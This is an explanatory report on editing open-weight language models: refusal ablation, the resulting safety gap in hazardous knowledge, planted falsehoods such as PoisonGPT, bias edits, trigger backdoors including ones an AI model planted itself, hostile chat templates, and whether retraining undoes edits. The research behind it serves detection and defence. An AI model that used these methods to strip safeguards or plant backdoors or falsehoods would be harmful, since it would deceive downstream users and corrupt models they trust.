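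Before a model refuses a harmful request, its internal computation contains a signal that the request is harmful, and this signal can survive when the refusal is gone. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that three chat models from the Llama and Qwen families encode harmfulness and refusal in different places.

They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it, just before the model starts to answer. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept still fell mostly among the harmful ones. At the end of the template, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused fell among the refusals.

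Grouping alone could be a coincidence, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations. They calculated a direction from each point, in the same way as the brevity direction in the previous section. They then added a question to harmless requests, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the model represents perceived harm separately from refusal, since otherwise both pushes should have had the same effect.

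An edit that weakens a model's refusals may leave its ability to detect harm intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, while their internal harm signal stayed almost unchanged. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), a study of models that process speech, found that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusal but preserved detection of harm, even when up to 87% of attacks succeeded.

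Refusal ablation seems to behave in the same way. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), ablation cut the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero on an OLMo model and from 100% to zero on a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% on a Llama model. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect moral content in a model's activations, were 100% accurate on all three models before and after ablation. The test was so easy that these perfect scores could hide partial damage.

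The surviving signal protects users only if another program reads it. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, which classifies each request by the harm signal in the model's activations. On Qwen2, it flagged 75% of harmful requests that had got past the model through persuasive wording, while Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model from Meta, flagged 17.8%. On requests wrapped in a deceptive template, Latent Guard flagged 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 91.4%. A firm that had unknowingly chosen a weakened fine-tune could use this kind of guard, but someone who removed refusal on purpose would not run it.

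### Hazardous knowledge

Training a model to refuse doesn't remove what it learned in pretraining, and removing the refusal adds no new knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested both claims by comparing models before and after their safeguards were removed by fine-tuning or refusal ablation.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but they stand in for hazardous knowledge that nobody would want to publish as a test. To keep refusal from affecting the score, the researchers counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. To measure willingness, they used a separate set of openly dangerous requests and counted how many each model answered.

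On the biology questions, Llama 3 models ranged from about 55% correct at 1 billion weights to about 85% at 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores. Compliance with dangerous biology requests changed enormously, from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two figures to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability:

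$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

The safety gap is $E$ after removal minus $E$ before. Suppose every original model complies with 4% of requests and every stripped one with 95%. For the largest model, $E$ rises from 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.034 to 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.808, a gap of 0.77. For the smallest, the gap is 0.55 × 0.95 − 0.55 × 0.04 = 0.50. The gap widens with size even though compliance rates are the same across sizes, because refusals block access to more knowledge in the larger model.

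This pattern matches what Dombrowski and colleagues measured in the Llama models and in a range of Qwen models. It also fits Sokhansanj's finding that size made no consistent difference, since Sokhansanj counted only whether models were willing to comply. A small stripped model may agree to as many requests as a large one but be less able to help with them.

The product $E$ is a rough measure, so the upward trend is more credible than any single value. A model that had no relevant knowledge and never refused would still score 0.25 by guessing on four-option questions. As Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, a model may also do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones in the same field, in which case $E$ is too high. They could not run refusal ablation on the largest Llama model, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy instead.

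The original models' scores stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size. A developer who tests only the guarded model could therefore conclude that a new, larger release is no more dangerous than the last, even though most of the added danger appears only after someone removes the safeguards. Hadley writes that no major open-weight release has come with a published attempt by the developer to remove its own guardrails. That seems slightly overstated, since OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss was such an attempt, but it is hard to think of many others.

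If the developer left hazardous material out of pretraining, that omission still gives the public some protection after an edit removes the model's refusals. The edited model will respond to hazardous requests, but it can provide little useful information unless someone supplies the missing knowledge.

### Accuracy on ordinary tasks

People who publish ablated models often describe the edit as surgical, meaning it removes refusal and nothing else. On general knowledge tests this is close to true. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives results for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. After ablation of the refusal direction, four of the six scored slightly higher, by at most 0.7 points, small enough to be chance. Of the other two, Gemma-3-27B lost 0.2 points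 and Qwen3-32B lost 2.1.

As a control, the same study repeated the edit with a random direction in place of the refusal direction, to measure how much damage comes from altering the weights at all. On Qwen3-32B, the random edit left the score almost unchanged (74.8%, compared with 74.7% for the original), while refusal ablation lowered it to 72.6%. The drop may therefore be related to refusal itself, but a two-point difference on a sample of 1,000 questions is too small to establish this.

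Results vary more across a wider range of models and methods. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the average change in capability ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. The measured change also depends on the test. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) identifies school arithmetic problems as especially sensitive, because an error in one step carries through to the final answer. A multiple-choice question needs only one correct choice, so it can miss this damage.

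An ablated copy of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads scores 83.8% on MMLU, close to the original's 84.4%. But on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, such as whether juice fasts remove toxins from the body, it scores 34.5%, against 40.3% for the original. Perhaps these questions resemble those a model has learned to treat with caution, or perhaps the edit makes agreeable answers more likely. The publisher describes the ablation method as crude, and that could also be to blame, since nobody has compared this copy with a more careful ablation of the same model.

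Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning usually lowers the quality of its answers more than removing them by ablation. When Dombrowski and colleagues had another model grade answers to harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned copies typically scored 10 to 30 points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. The ablated copies scored about the same as the originals. A model can therefore lose its safeguards without its answers getting worse, so a drop in quality is not a reliable sign that someone has removed them.

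### Judgment in ordinary decisions

Unlike knowledge tests, many everyday uses of a model have no right answers, so an edit could change the responses it tends to give in those cases without affecting its test scores. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such a change using a task unrelated to harmful requests.

Fafuła tested Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and an ablated copy of each. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read reports from four analysts and a debate transcript, then predicted whether a share would rise or fall and stated its confidence. Fafuła used 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks and asked for each prediction five times, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total.

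Share prices over a week are close to unpredictable, and none of the models showed any skill at predicting them. A steady difference between an original and its edited copy must therefore come from inclination rather than better forecasting. The two originals made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, so the edit wasn't revealing opinions that refusals had hidden.

Fafuła tried to ensure that only the weights differed. Both ablated copies came from the same publisher, and all four models ran at their published precision, on the same software and with an identical prompt. Even so, the ablated Gemma's files included an older chat template that garbled part of the prompt, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. An earlier pilot had compared copies compressed with different tools, and the cleaner experiment did not reproduce its main finding. Comparisons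 between a community checkpoint and its original may therefore reflect differences other than the weights.

Both ablated models predicted a rise more often than their originals, Gemma by 12.2 percentage points and Qwen by 7.4. A rising market can't explain the gap, because each ablated model was given the same evidence as its original. The gap remained in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. In simulated trading, the ablated Gemma did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as one would expect from a model that predicts a rise more often.

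On a scale from 0 to 1, average stated confidence rose by 0.109 in the ablated Qwen and fell by 0.008 in the ablated Gemma. Although Gemma's average barely changed, the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Both copies used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticise their own decisions, even though Gemma's stated confidence had fallen slightly. A user therefore couldn't apply the same correction to every ablated model.

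The optimism result is the strongest of these, because Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data. A second prediction, about very low confidence, failed, and the list of doubt words was written after the run. All the evidence comes from one task in Polish and from one publisher, whose method isn't fully public. The experiment also lacked a copy with a random edit of similar size, like the one in the MMLU tests. It shows that these ablated models decide differently from their originals, but not whether removing refusal caused the difference or any comparable change to the weights would have done the same.

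The cause may not matter much to someone who uses such a model as an agent. The ablated Qwen followed instructions exactly as well as the original on every measure Fafuła took, so a company that checked only those measures would have seen no reason for concern.

### Whether a public pretrained model makes the edit harmless

Many developers publish the chat model they trained to refuse alongside the pretrained model, which has no refusal to remove. One argument is that an edited chat model therefore adds no risk, since anyone who wants a model without safeguards can already download one.

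Han and Takahashi's audit allows a rough check because it scored both kinds of model with the same tests. The table shows the difference in points from the safety-trained Llama-3.2-1B, where negative numbers mean worse results.

| Derivative or relative | Safety | Cyber misuse | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | −17.5 | −34.5 | −13.5 |
| Refusal-ablated copy | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
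| Average of six fine-tunes | −3.3 | −0.8 | −10.1 |

The objection is right that unsafe answers were already available, since by these scores the pretrained model is much less safe than the ablated copy. But the pretrained model is also much less capable, while the ablated copy keeps nearly all of the chat model's general ability. An edit can therefore produce a capable assistant that doesn't refuse, which neither the published pretrained model nor the published chat model offers.

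This copy is a weak example of that combination, because it lost only 1.9 points on safety and hardly differs from the chat model on anything. The larger models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested are stronger examples. They showed high compliance after removal, and ablation caused no visible loss in the quality of their answers. A fair test would give the same person the same time and money to turn a pretrained model into a willing assistant, then compare the result with an ablated chat model. A skilled attacker could probably train such an assistant fairly well, since instruction training is a common skill and data for it is easy to find, so the edited model would mostly save them work. Someone without those skills gains more, because the edited model is ready to download.

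The counter-terrorism pilot tested a related objection, that the information is on the internet anyway, by running web searches for each request and grading what the model added. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found. Most of these models still had their safeguards, so the result doesn't show how much an edit adds. It does suggest that an edited model should be compared with whatever else a person could get for the same effort, not only with a bare pretrained model.

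The objection also holds only if the user wants a model without safeguards. A firm that fine-tunes a chat model to sort news articles doesn't want that, and neither does a firm that downloads someone else's fine-tune for its customers. Both chose a chat model partly because it refuses harmful requests, and the existence of a pretrained version doesn't help them if those refusals have weakened without their noticing.

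## False facts, bias and backdoors hidden by editing

People who remove a model's refusals usually advertise the change, because their users want it. Edits that add a false fact, a prejudice or a hidden trigger do harm only as long as users don't know about them. An editor can publish such a model as an ordinary improvement or as a copy of the original.

### PoisonGPT

In the best-known example, from July 2023, the company Mithril Security changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, describe how they made the change with ROME, the single-fact editor whose arithmetic an earlier section explains. When asked who first set foot on the Moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut who was the first person in space. It correctly answered another question asked as a check.

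Mithril uploaded the model to the Hub under the name "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the correct name. Huynh and Hardouin imagined a school that loads the wrong copy and builds a history chatbot on it. They also tested the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. A platform that screened uploads with such a test would have accepted both.

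Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly said the model was malicious. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people had downloaded it more than 40 times by then. The model's page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit, and that probably nobody had used it in a real product. Mithril was promoting its own tool for certifying where models come from. A Hugging Face spokesperson called Mithril's framing an advertisement, but agreed that current ways of examining models can miss critical behaviour.

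The demonstration proved that someone could publish a deliberately falsified model in the normal format without the platform stopping it. The platform removed the model after Mithril admitted the falsification, and Mithril then offered the same model under its own name for testing. The demonstration did not prove that the trick would fool anyone, since nobody is known to have relied on the model. The benchmark result is also weaker than it sounds, because ToxiGen has nothing to do with Moon landings and nearly equal scores were to be expected.

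### Why a general benchmark misses a narrow edit

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ questions and an edit changes the answers to $k$ of them. The score can then move by at most

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{k}{N} \text{ percentage points}$$

A 2026 study of backdoors used seven multiple-choice benchmarks with 6,026 questions in total, so one changed answer moves the combined score by 0.017 points. If each of the consultant's dozen edited facts had its own question, the score would move by 0.2 points. A different selection of questions would also change the score slightly. For a score of 60% on a test of this size, the standard error from that selection is about 0.63 points, nearly 40 times the effect of a single edited fact.

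A tester who has the original model can remove this source of noise by running both versions on the same questions. But harmless changes such as quantisation also alter a few answers, so one difference in thousands would be hard to notice. Most edited facts don't appear in any benchmark, so $k$ is zero for them.

A test on the right subject would easily catch the same edit, but the tester would have to suspect that subject beforehand. If PoisonGPT had given wrong answers to 15 of 20 questions about the first Moon landing, its score on those questions would have fallen by 75 percentage points.

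### Cheap edits and unchecked uploads

In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues argue that the way people share models makes editing dangerous. With free software libraries and worked examples, someone with little programming skill can make a cheap, precise edit and upload the result to a site that doesn't check it. Youssef and colleagues add that users already expect AI models to make mistakes, so someone who notices a false answer will probably blame the model's quality rather than suspect tampering.

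One of the three objections the paper discusses is that editing damages models so badly that nobody would use them. Youssef and colleagues reply that researchers soon fixed the worst failures of ROME, and that other kinds of editing seem free of them. More recent evidence is less favourable to editing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers, and asked again under realistic conditions. On a Llama 2 model, the edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, while earlier studies had reported about 96%. The usual tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote, and had ignored anything it wrote afterwards.

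The 38.5% average includes two methods, GRACE and WISE, that depend on extra memory and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The four methods that only change existing weights averaged 52%, and ROME reached 58.5%. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits, but the average success rate fell to about 10% after 1,000 consecutive edits.

Models that reason in writing before they answer are harder to edit. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested an eight-billion-parameter model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. A single ROME edit took hold only 36% of the time, partly because the model's reasoning often led it back to the old fact. The edits also reduced the share of unrelated questions that the model answered as expected from 15.5% to 3.0%. Ten ROME edits lowered the model's accuracy on reasoning tests by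 less than three points, but 100 edits brought it close to zero. AlphaEdit, a newer method, caused little loss of reasoning even after 100 edits.

The objection therefore has some force when an attacker wants to rewrite hundreds of facts, but much less when the attacker wants to plant a single lie. Even with a 36% success rate, an attacker planting one lie can try several edits, test each one and publish only a copy that works.

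Another objection is that most people use closed models such as ChatGPT, so an edited open model would reach few of them. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organisations with sensitive data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee of a closed-model company could edit its model. Sokhansanj's survey gives stronger evidence of reach, with roughly 43 million downloads of modified models. But those downloads were spread over thousands of repositories, and PoisonGPT was downloaded only about 40 times, so an attacker who has made a convincing edit still has to persuade people to choose that copy.

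Youssef and colleagues argue that editing creates a new risk even though unedited models already make false and biased statements, because an attacker can choose the falsehood and many detection methods look for broad patterns that a narrow edit doesn't produce. This seems right, although ordinary training can also plant a chosen falsehood. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) got a Llama 3 model to repeat false claims about everyday subjects 90% of the time with ROME and 88% with fine-tuning of a single layer, so ROME had no real advantage on that model.

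### How far a false fact spreads

A planted falsehood does more harm if the model also uses it to work out other answers. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 6,863 items from four existing datasets. Of these, 5,936 concern misinformation, 800 unsafe or unethical behaviour and 127 bias. Most of the misinformation items need two or more steps of reasoning. For example, a model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris should also say that it is in France.

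The table shows ROME's results on false facts. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of answers that agreed with the planted fact, before and after editing. Related questions test whether the fact carries over to closely connected wording, such as another name for the same subject. The last column gives the percentage of other answers that the edit left intact.

| Model | Direct question | Related question | Multi-step question | Other answers preserved |
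|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0 → 99.1 | 22.1 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.0 | 41.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.4 → 87.2 | 25.5 → 53.9 | 21.5 → 24.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2 → 99.4 | 21.9 → 56.0 | 16.7 → 18.3 | 41.5 |

The edited models nearly always repeated the falsehood when asked about it directly, but they rarely applied it in multi-step reasoning. Mao and colleagues had more success with runtime methods such as WISE, which raised multi-step agreement on Llama 3 to 47.9%, but an ordinary checkpoint can't include these methods. Yang and colleagues' findings are also a reason to treat the near-perfect scores on direct questions with caution.

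The last column is more surprising, because ROME seems to have disturbed at least half of the answers it should have left alone. Yet on Llama 3, false-fact edits lowered scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.3 points. This is probably because the questions in the last column are much more closely related to the edited subjects than those in general benchmarks. If so, testers would see the side effects of a false fact only if they asked about neighbouring facts.

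Success also depends on the type of falsehood. When Chen and colleagues used ROME to plant falsehoods in Llama 3, direct success fell from 90% to 52% for claims full of specialist terms, such as one about the effect of bone-forming cells on nerve insulation. In two of the five models, however, planting the specialist claims succeeded slightly more often.

### Bias beyond the edited sentence

A prejudiced statement edited into a model can apparently affect a wider range of answers than a false fact about the Moon, which mostly affects questions about the Moon. Chen and colleagues used ROME to plant single sentences, such as one linking poor performance in maths to women. Llama 3's rate of biased answers to direct questions about the planted stereotypes rose from 44% to 92% for gender and from 14.8% to 100% for race. Judging by these percentages, each test set had only about 25 questions.

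They then tested the edited models on BBQ, a larger set of questions that don't contain enough information to answer. In one question, a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the model has to answer which of them is the secretary. The unbiased answer is that there is no way to know. After being edited with one sentence about gender, Llama 3 gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation as well. These results are averages over five sentences for each category.

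One possible reason is that the edit teaches the model to name a person when it should say that it doesn't know, which would raise every bias score at once. That would be a smaller change than a general shift in the model's attitudes, but just as harmful in a program that sorts job applications. Chen and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

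Llama 3 scored about equally well on general benchmarks after edits that planted bias, planted falsehoods or corrected real mistakes, so the scores didn't separate harmful edits from benign ones. The bias result in *EditRisk-Bench* shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because its averages and error margins match Chen and colleagues' to the last decimal.

Editing can also weaken refusal without targeting it. Youssef and colleagues cite work by Rima Hazra and others, who used ROME to plant an unethical answer on one topic. The edited models gave more unethical answers on other topics too.

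### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behavior only when a particular word or symbol, the trigger, appears in its input. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications. An attacker who has planted a backdoor could get any application approved by including the trigger.

Backdoors used to require training on many doctored examples, which often damaged the rest of the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, planted them by editing two older open models instead. The edited GPT-2 XL classified every film review containing the trigger as negative. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 86.12% to 86.08% when the prompt included a few examples. On an unrelated set of conversational questions, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 44.5% to 44.3%, while conventional backdoor training on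 the same small amount of data lowered it to 33.4%.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that tests of BadEdit mostly covered classification, fact editing and dialogue sentiment, so it is uncertain how well the method works on more complex text. *MEGen* (2024) extended the approach to text the model writes freely, and reports high success with few false alarms.

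By late 2026, an attacker no longer had to understand the editing. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose AI model, DeepSeek Flash, a plain-language description of a backdoor and let it work out the weight changes by itself. In 18 sessions on three small open models, the backdoors worked on 99.2% of positive reviews that contained the trigger, and on 97.6% when the reviews came from a different source. A session took 16.5 minutes on average and cost $1.74.

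On this study's seven benchmarks, which have 6,026 questions, the average score improved by 0.07 points, or about four questions. One successful edit changed 6,144 numbers, about 0.0005% of the model. The backdoors were also fairly precise. On inputs that only resembled the trigger, the largest increase in errors averaged 3.7 points on the kind of review used for editing and 6.5 points on the other kind.

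*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether five AI models could plant backdoors under stricter conditions, in which they could inspect a target network's weights but not run it. All five succeeded on a simple network that recognises handwritten digits, but only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on an image classifier and a small language model. In one version of the language model, it changed 0.02% of the weights, and the edited model then classified all 1,710 test articles containing the trigger as sports news. Accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%.

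Larger models may also be vulnerable. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers backdoor insertion and detection on 18 checkpoints with up to 31.3 billion weights. It used a more conventional method guided by training signals, and one edit changed only about 0.0002% of a model's weights. Comparing that edited model with the original still revealed a large outlier, but most recipients never make this comparison.

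### Harm in the weights and in the files beside them

Liu and colleagues kept the tokenizer, prompt template and software unchanged and loaded the edited weights in a fresh process without the editor, so the backdoor had to be in the weights. In a real download, the accompanying files could also be harmful, and they need different checks.

| Where the harm sits | What it could do | Do safe formats or malware scans help? | What a recipient can do |
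|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | Take over the user's computer during loading | Yes: safetensors can't carry such code, and scans look for it | Refuse the old format |
| Chat template | Add a hidden instruction to conversations | Hardly, since the file can be valid text | Read it, or use the developer's copy |
| Tokenizer | Swap one word for another | Hardly, for the same reason | Compare it with the developer's copy |
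| Weights | Give a false answer or respond to a trigger | No | Test the right subject, or compare with the original weights |

Safetensors and malware scans guard against hostile code, but neither checks what a model has learned. Safetensors also covers only the weight file, and the same repository may include program code that some models need to run.

Chat templates deserve more attention. A template can contain conditions as well as fixed text, so a hostile one could add an instruction only when a conversation mentions a certain company. A template can also change a model's behaviour by accident, as the outdated one did in Fafuła's investment experiment.

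A suspicious recipient can often replace the template and tokenizer with the developer's versions and keep the rest of the download. This doesn't work for the weights, since people usually choose a derivative for its altered weights. Statistical methods can detect some fact edits in the weights, as a later section explains, but routine malware scans don't use them.

### Laboratory results and real incidents

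Of the attacks described here, only PoisonGPT is known to have appeared on a public site under a misleading name, and its makers revealed it themselves. Youssef and colleagues' overview of malicious uses lists only research papers. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that others might already have used editing to spread misinformation or bias, but gave no example. The evidence shows that these attacks are possible and require few resources, but gives no basis for estimating how common they are.

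A lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong drug dose, they will probably take it for an ordinary error, and a backdoor may respond only to the attacker. But an attacker who wants to spread a false story can publish it without first making an edited model popular. Hidden edits make more sense against a specific organisation that has already chosen which model to run, especially if the attacker can supply or replace its copy.

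## What retraining, compression and merging do to an edited model

People often change an edited model again before they use it. They fine-tune it for a task, quantise it to run on a cheaper machine, or merge it with another model. Each of these steps can weaken the edit, which helps users if fine-tuning erases a planted falsehood but may harm them if quantisation restores hazardous knowledge that a developer had removed. The same steps also affect the base model's refusal training.

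### Refusal can return while the edit stays in place

An earlier section derives the brevity edit that Glass and colleagues made to five chat models. They gave the same models a second edit, refusal ablation, and then trained all the weights of the edited models further in two ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Glass and colleagues ran 1,024 steps of it on OpenOrca, a public collection of questions and answers, and estimate that about 0.1% of the answers in the collection are refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reinforcement learning run took about 420 steps and used prompts from a dataset that Anthropic published. This training also favours refusal because harmful answers get lower scores, but it includes no example refusals for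 the model to imitate.

The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model declined, according to an AI judge. The last column is a control, in which the original model received the supervised training without any edit.

| Model | Original | After ablation | Ablation, then supervised training | Ablation, then reinforcement learning | Supervised training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
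| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 94 |

Supervised training restored most of the lost refusals, although nobody had chosen the data for that purpose. The recovery was incomplete even for SOLAR, which ended slightly above its original refusal rate but below the 79% that the unedited SOLAR reached after the same training. On average, the edited and retrained models still answered about four in ten harmful requests.

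The reinforcement learning and supervised training runs used different data and settings, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning preserves edits better. Glass and colleagues think the main factor is how strongly the training works against the edited behaviour. Results for the brevity edit partly support this. OpenOrca contains little that rewards long answers, and after supervised training the average answer grew only from 60.7 to 68.6 tokens. But on the same data SOLAR went from 72 tokens back to 128, about its original length, and Qwen3-14B went from 17 back to 27, close to its original 31, so something about the individual model must matter too. The experiment also did not vary the share of refusals in the dataset, so it doesn't show how many are needed.

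The obvious explanation for the recovery is that training put the refusal direction back into the weights. Glass and colleagues checked this with a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{trained}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the refusal direction, and $\lVert d^{\top}W\rVert$ measures how strongly a matrix $W$ can write along it. The ratio is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if the matrix writes along $d$ as strongly as it did before the edit. After supervised training of the ablated models, the ratio averaged 0.010 and never exceeded 0.019.

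A second measure compared the whole change made by training with the exact reverse of the edit. Across all 20 runs, training undid at most 0.79% of an edit. It changed the weights 2.9 times as much along $d$ as along random directions, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the one the edit had removed.

A toy model shows how behaviour can return without the edit being undone. Suppose a model declines a request when the score

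$$s = pA + qB$$

is above 0.5, where $A$ and $B$ are two internal signals that both equal 1 for a harmful request. At first $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, so $s = 1$ and the model declines. Ablation sets $p$ to 0, which lowers $s$ to 0.1, and the model complies. Training on a few refusals then raises $q$ to 0.6. The model declines again, but $p$ is still 0, and anyone who inspects $p$ will find the edit exactly as the editor left it.

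A real model has many more than two routes. The explanation fits the earlier finding that a model keeps its internal signal of harm after it stops refusing, because training would then only have to reconnect that signal to the answer. This is still a hypothesis, because Glass and colleagues didn't trace the new routes. They also expect, but didn't test, that ablating the old direction again would not remove the recovered refusals.

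Traces of refusal ablation in a checkpoint therefore don't establish how the model behaves now. Someone could fine-tune an ablated model on ordinary data and publish a version that declines most harmful requests, even though its weights still contain nearly the whole edit.

### Edited facts fade, but unevenly

Later training can overwrite a fact edit, even though there is no earlier behavior for the model to return to. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured this in 254 configurations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They used MEMIT, MEND and AlphaEdit to write between 100 and 10,000 facts into each model, then fine-tuned the models on commonsense or multi-step reasoning questions, neither of which targeted the edited facts. Some runs trained all the weights, and others trained only an adapter (LoRA or its variant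 DoRA).

The table gives the percentage success rate of 1,000 edits before and after fine-tuning on the commonsense questions. An edit counts as successful here only if the model produces the new answer itself.

| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
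| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Edits usually faded after fine-tuning, but the amount varied so much that an average is not very informative. Full fine-tuning hardly affected GPT-J's edits but destroyed most of Llama 2's. Larger batches of edits tended to be more fragile. After LoRA fine-tuning, the success rate of GPT-J's MEMIT edits fell by about 10 points for a batch of 100 and 30 points for a batch of 10,000. MEND's success rate with 1,000 edits on Llama 3.1 also fell, from 82.2% to 63.4%, after DoRA fine-tuning.

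AlphaEdit's edits generally faded more than MEMIT's. To avoid damaging the model's existing knowledge, AlphaEdit writes new facts into directions that this knowledge barely uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this also makes the edits easier to lose, because fine-tuning can overwrite those directions with almost no loss of performance on the training task.

In a few configurations, fine-tuning left the success rate unchanged or improved it, as with MEMIT on GPT2-XL in the table. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to edits interfering with each other when many are made at once. One edit was meant to change the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, but the edited model output "United States". After fine-tuning it output "English", presumably because fine-tuning had erased another edit that was interfering with this one.

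When an edit disappears, the original fact doesn't necessarily come back. One model originally gave Paris as the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked. An edit changed the answer to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. Edited answers that were common words, such as "English" and "piano", tended to last, while rarer ones tended to be replaced, often by a more common word of the same kind. A firm that fine-tuned the consultant's edited model from the first section might likewise end up with a third drug dose that neither the original developer nor the consultant had put there.

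Facts learned in pretraining survive fine-tuning better than edited facts do. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts in GPT2-XL with 100 facts learned in pretraining. They tried four kinds of fine-tuning: on web text, on short factual statements, on classifying film reviews and on answering questions. Editing lowered recall of the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, but fine-tuning hardly lowered it further. Recall of the edited facts started at 100% and generally ended up lower than recall of the pretrained ones. Many of these models contained only one edited fact, so even a single planted falsehood is less durable than a fact learned in pretraining.

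The type of training data also mattered. Facts edited with ROME or MEMIT were the most fragile under three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. But when the training data consisted of short factual statements in the same format as the edits, ROME's edits lasted better than those of any other method. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a new fact to the wording of the edit, so training on other kinds of text disrupts it.

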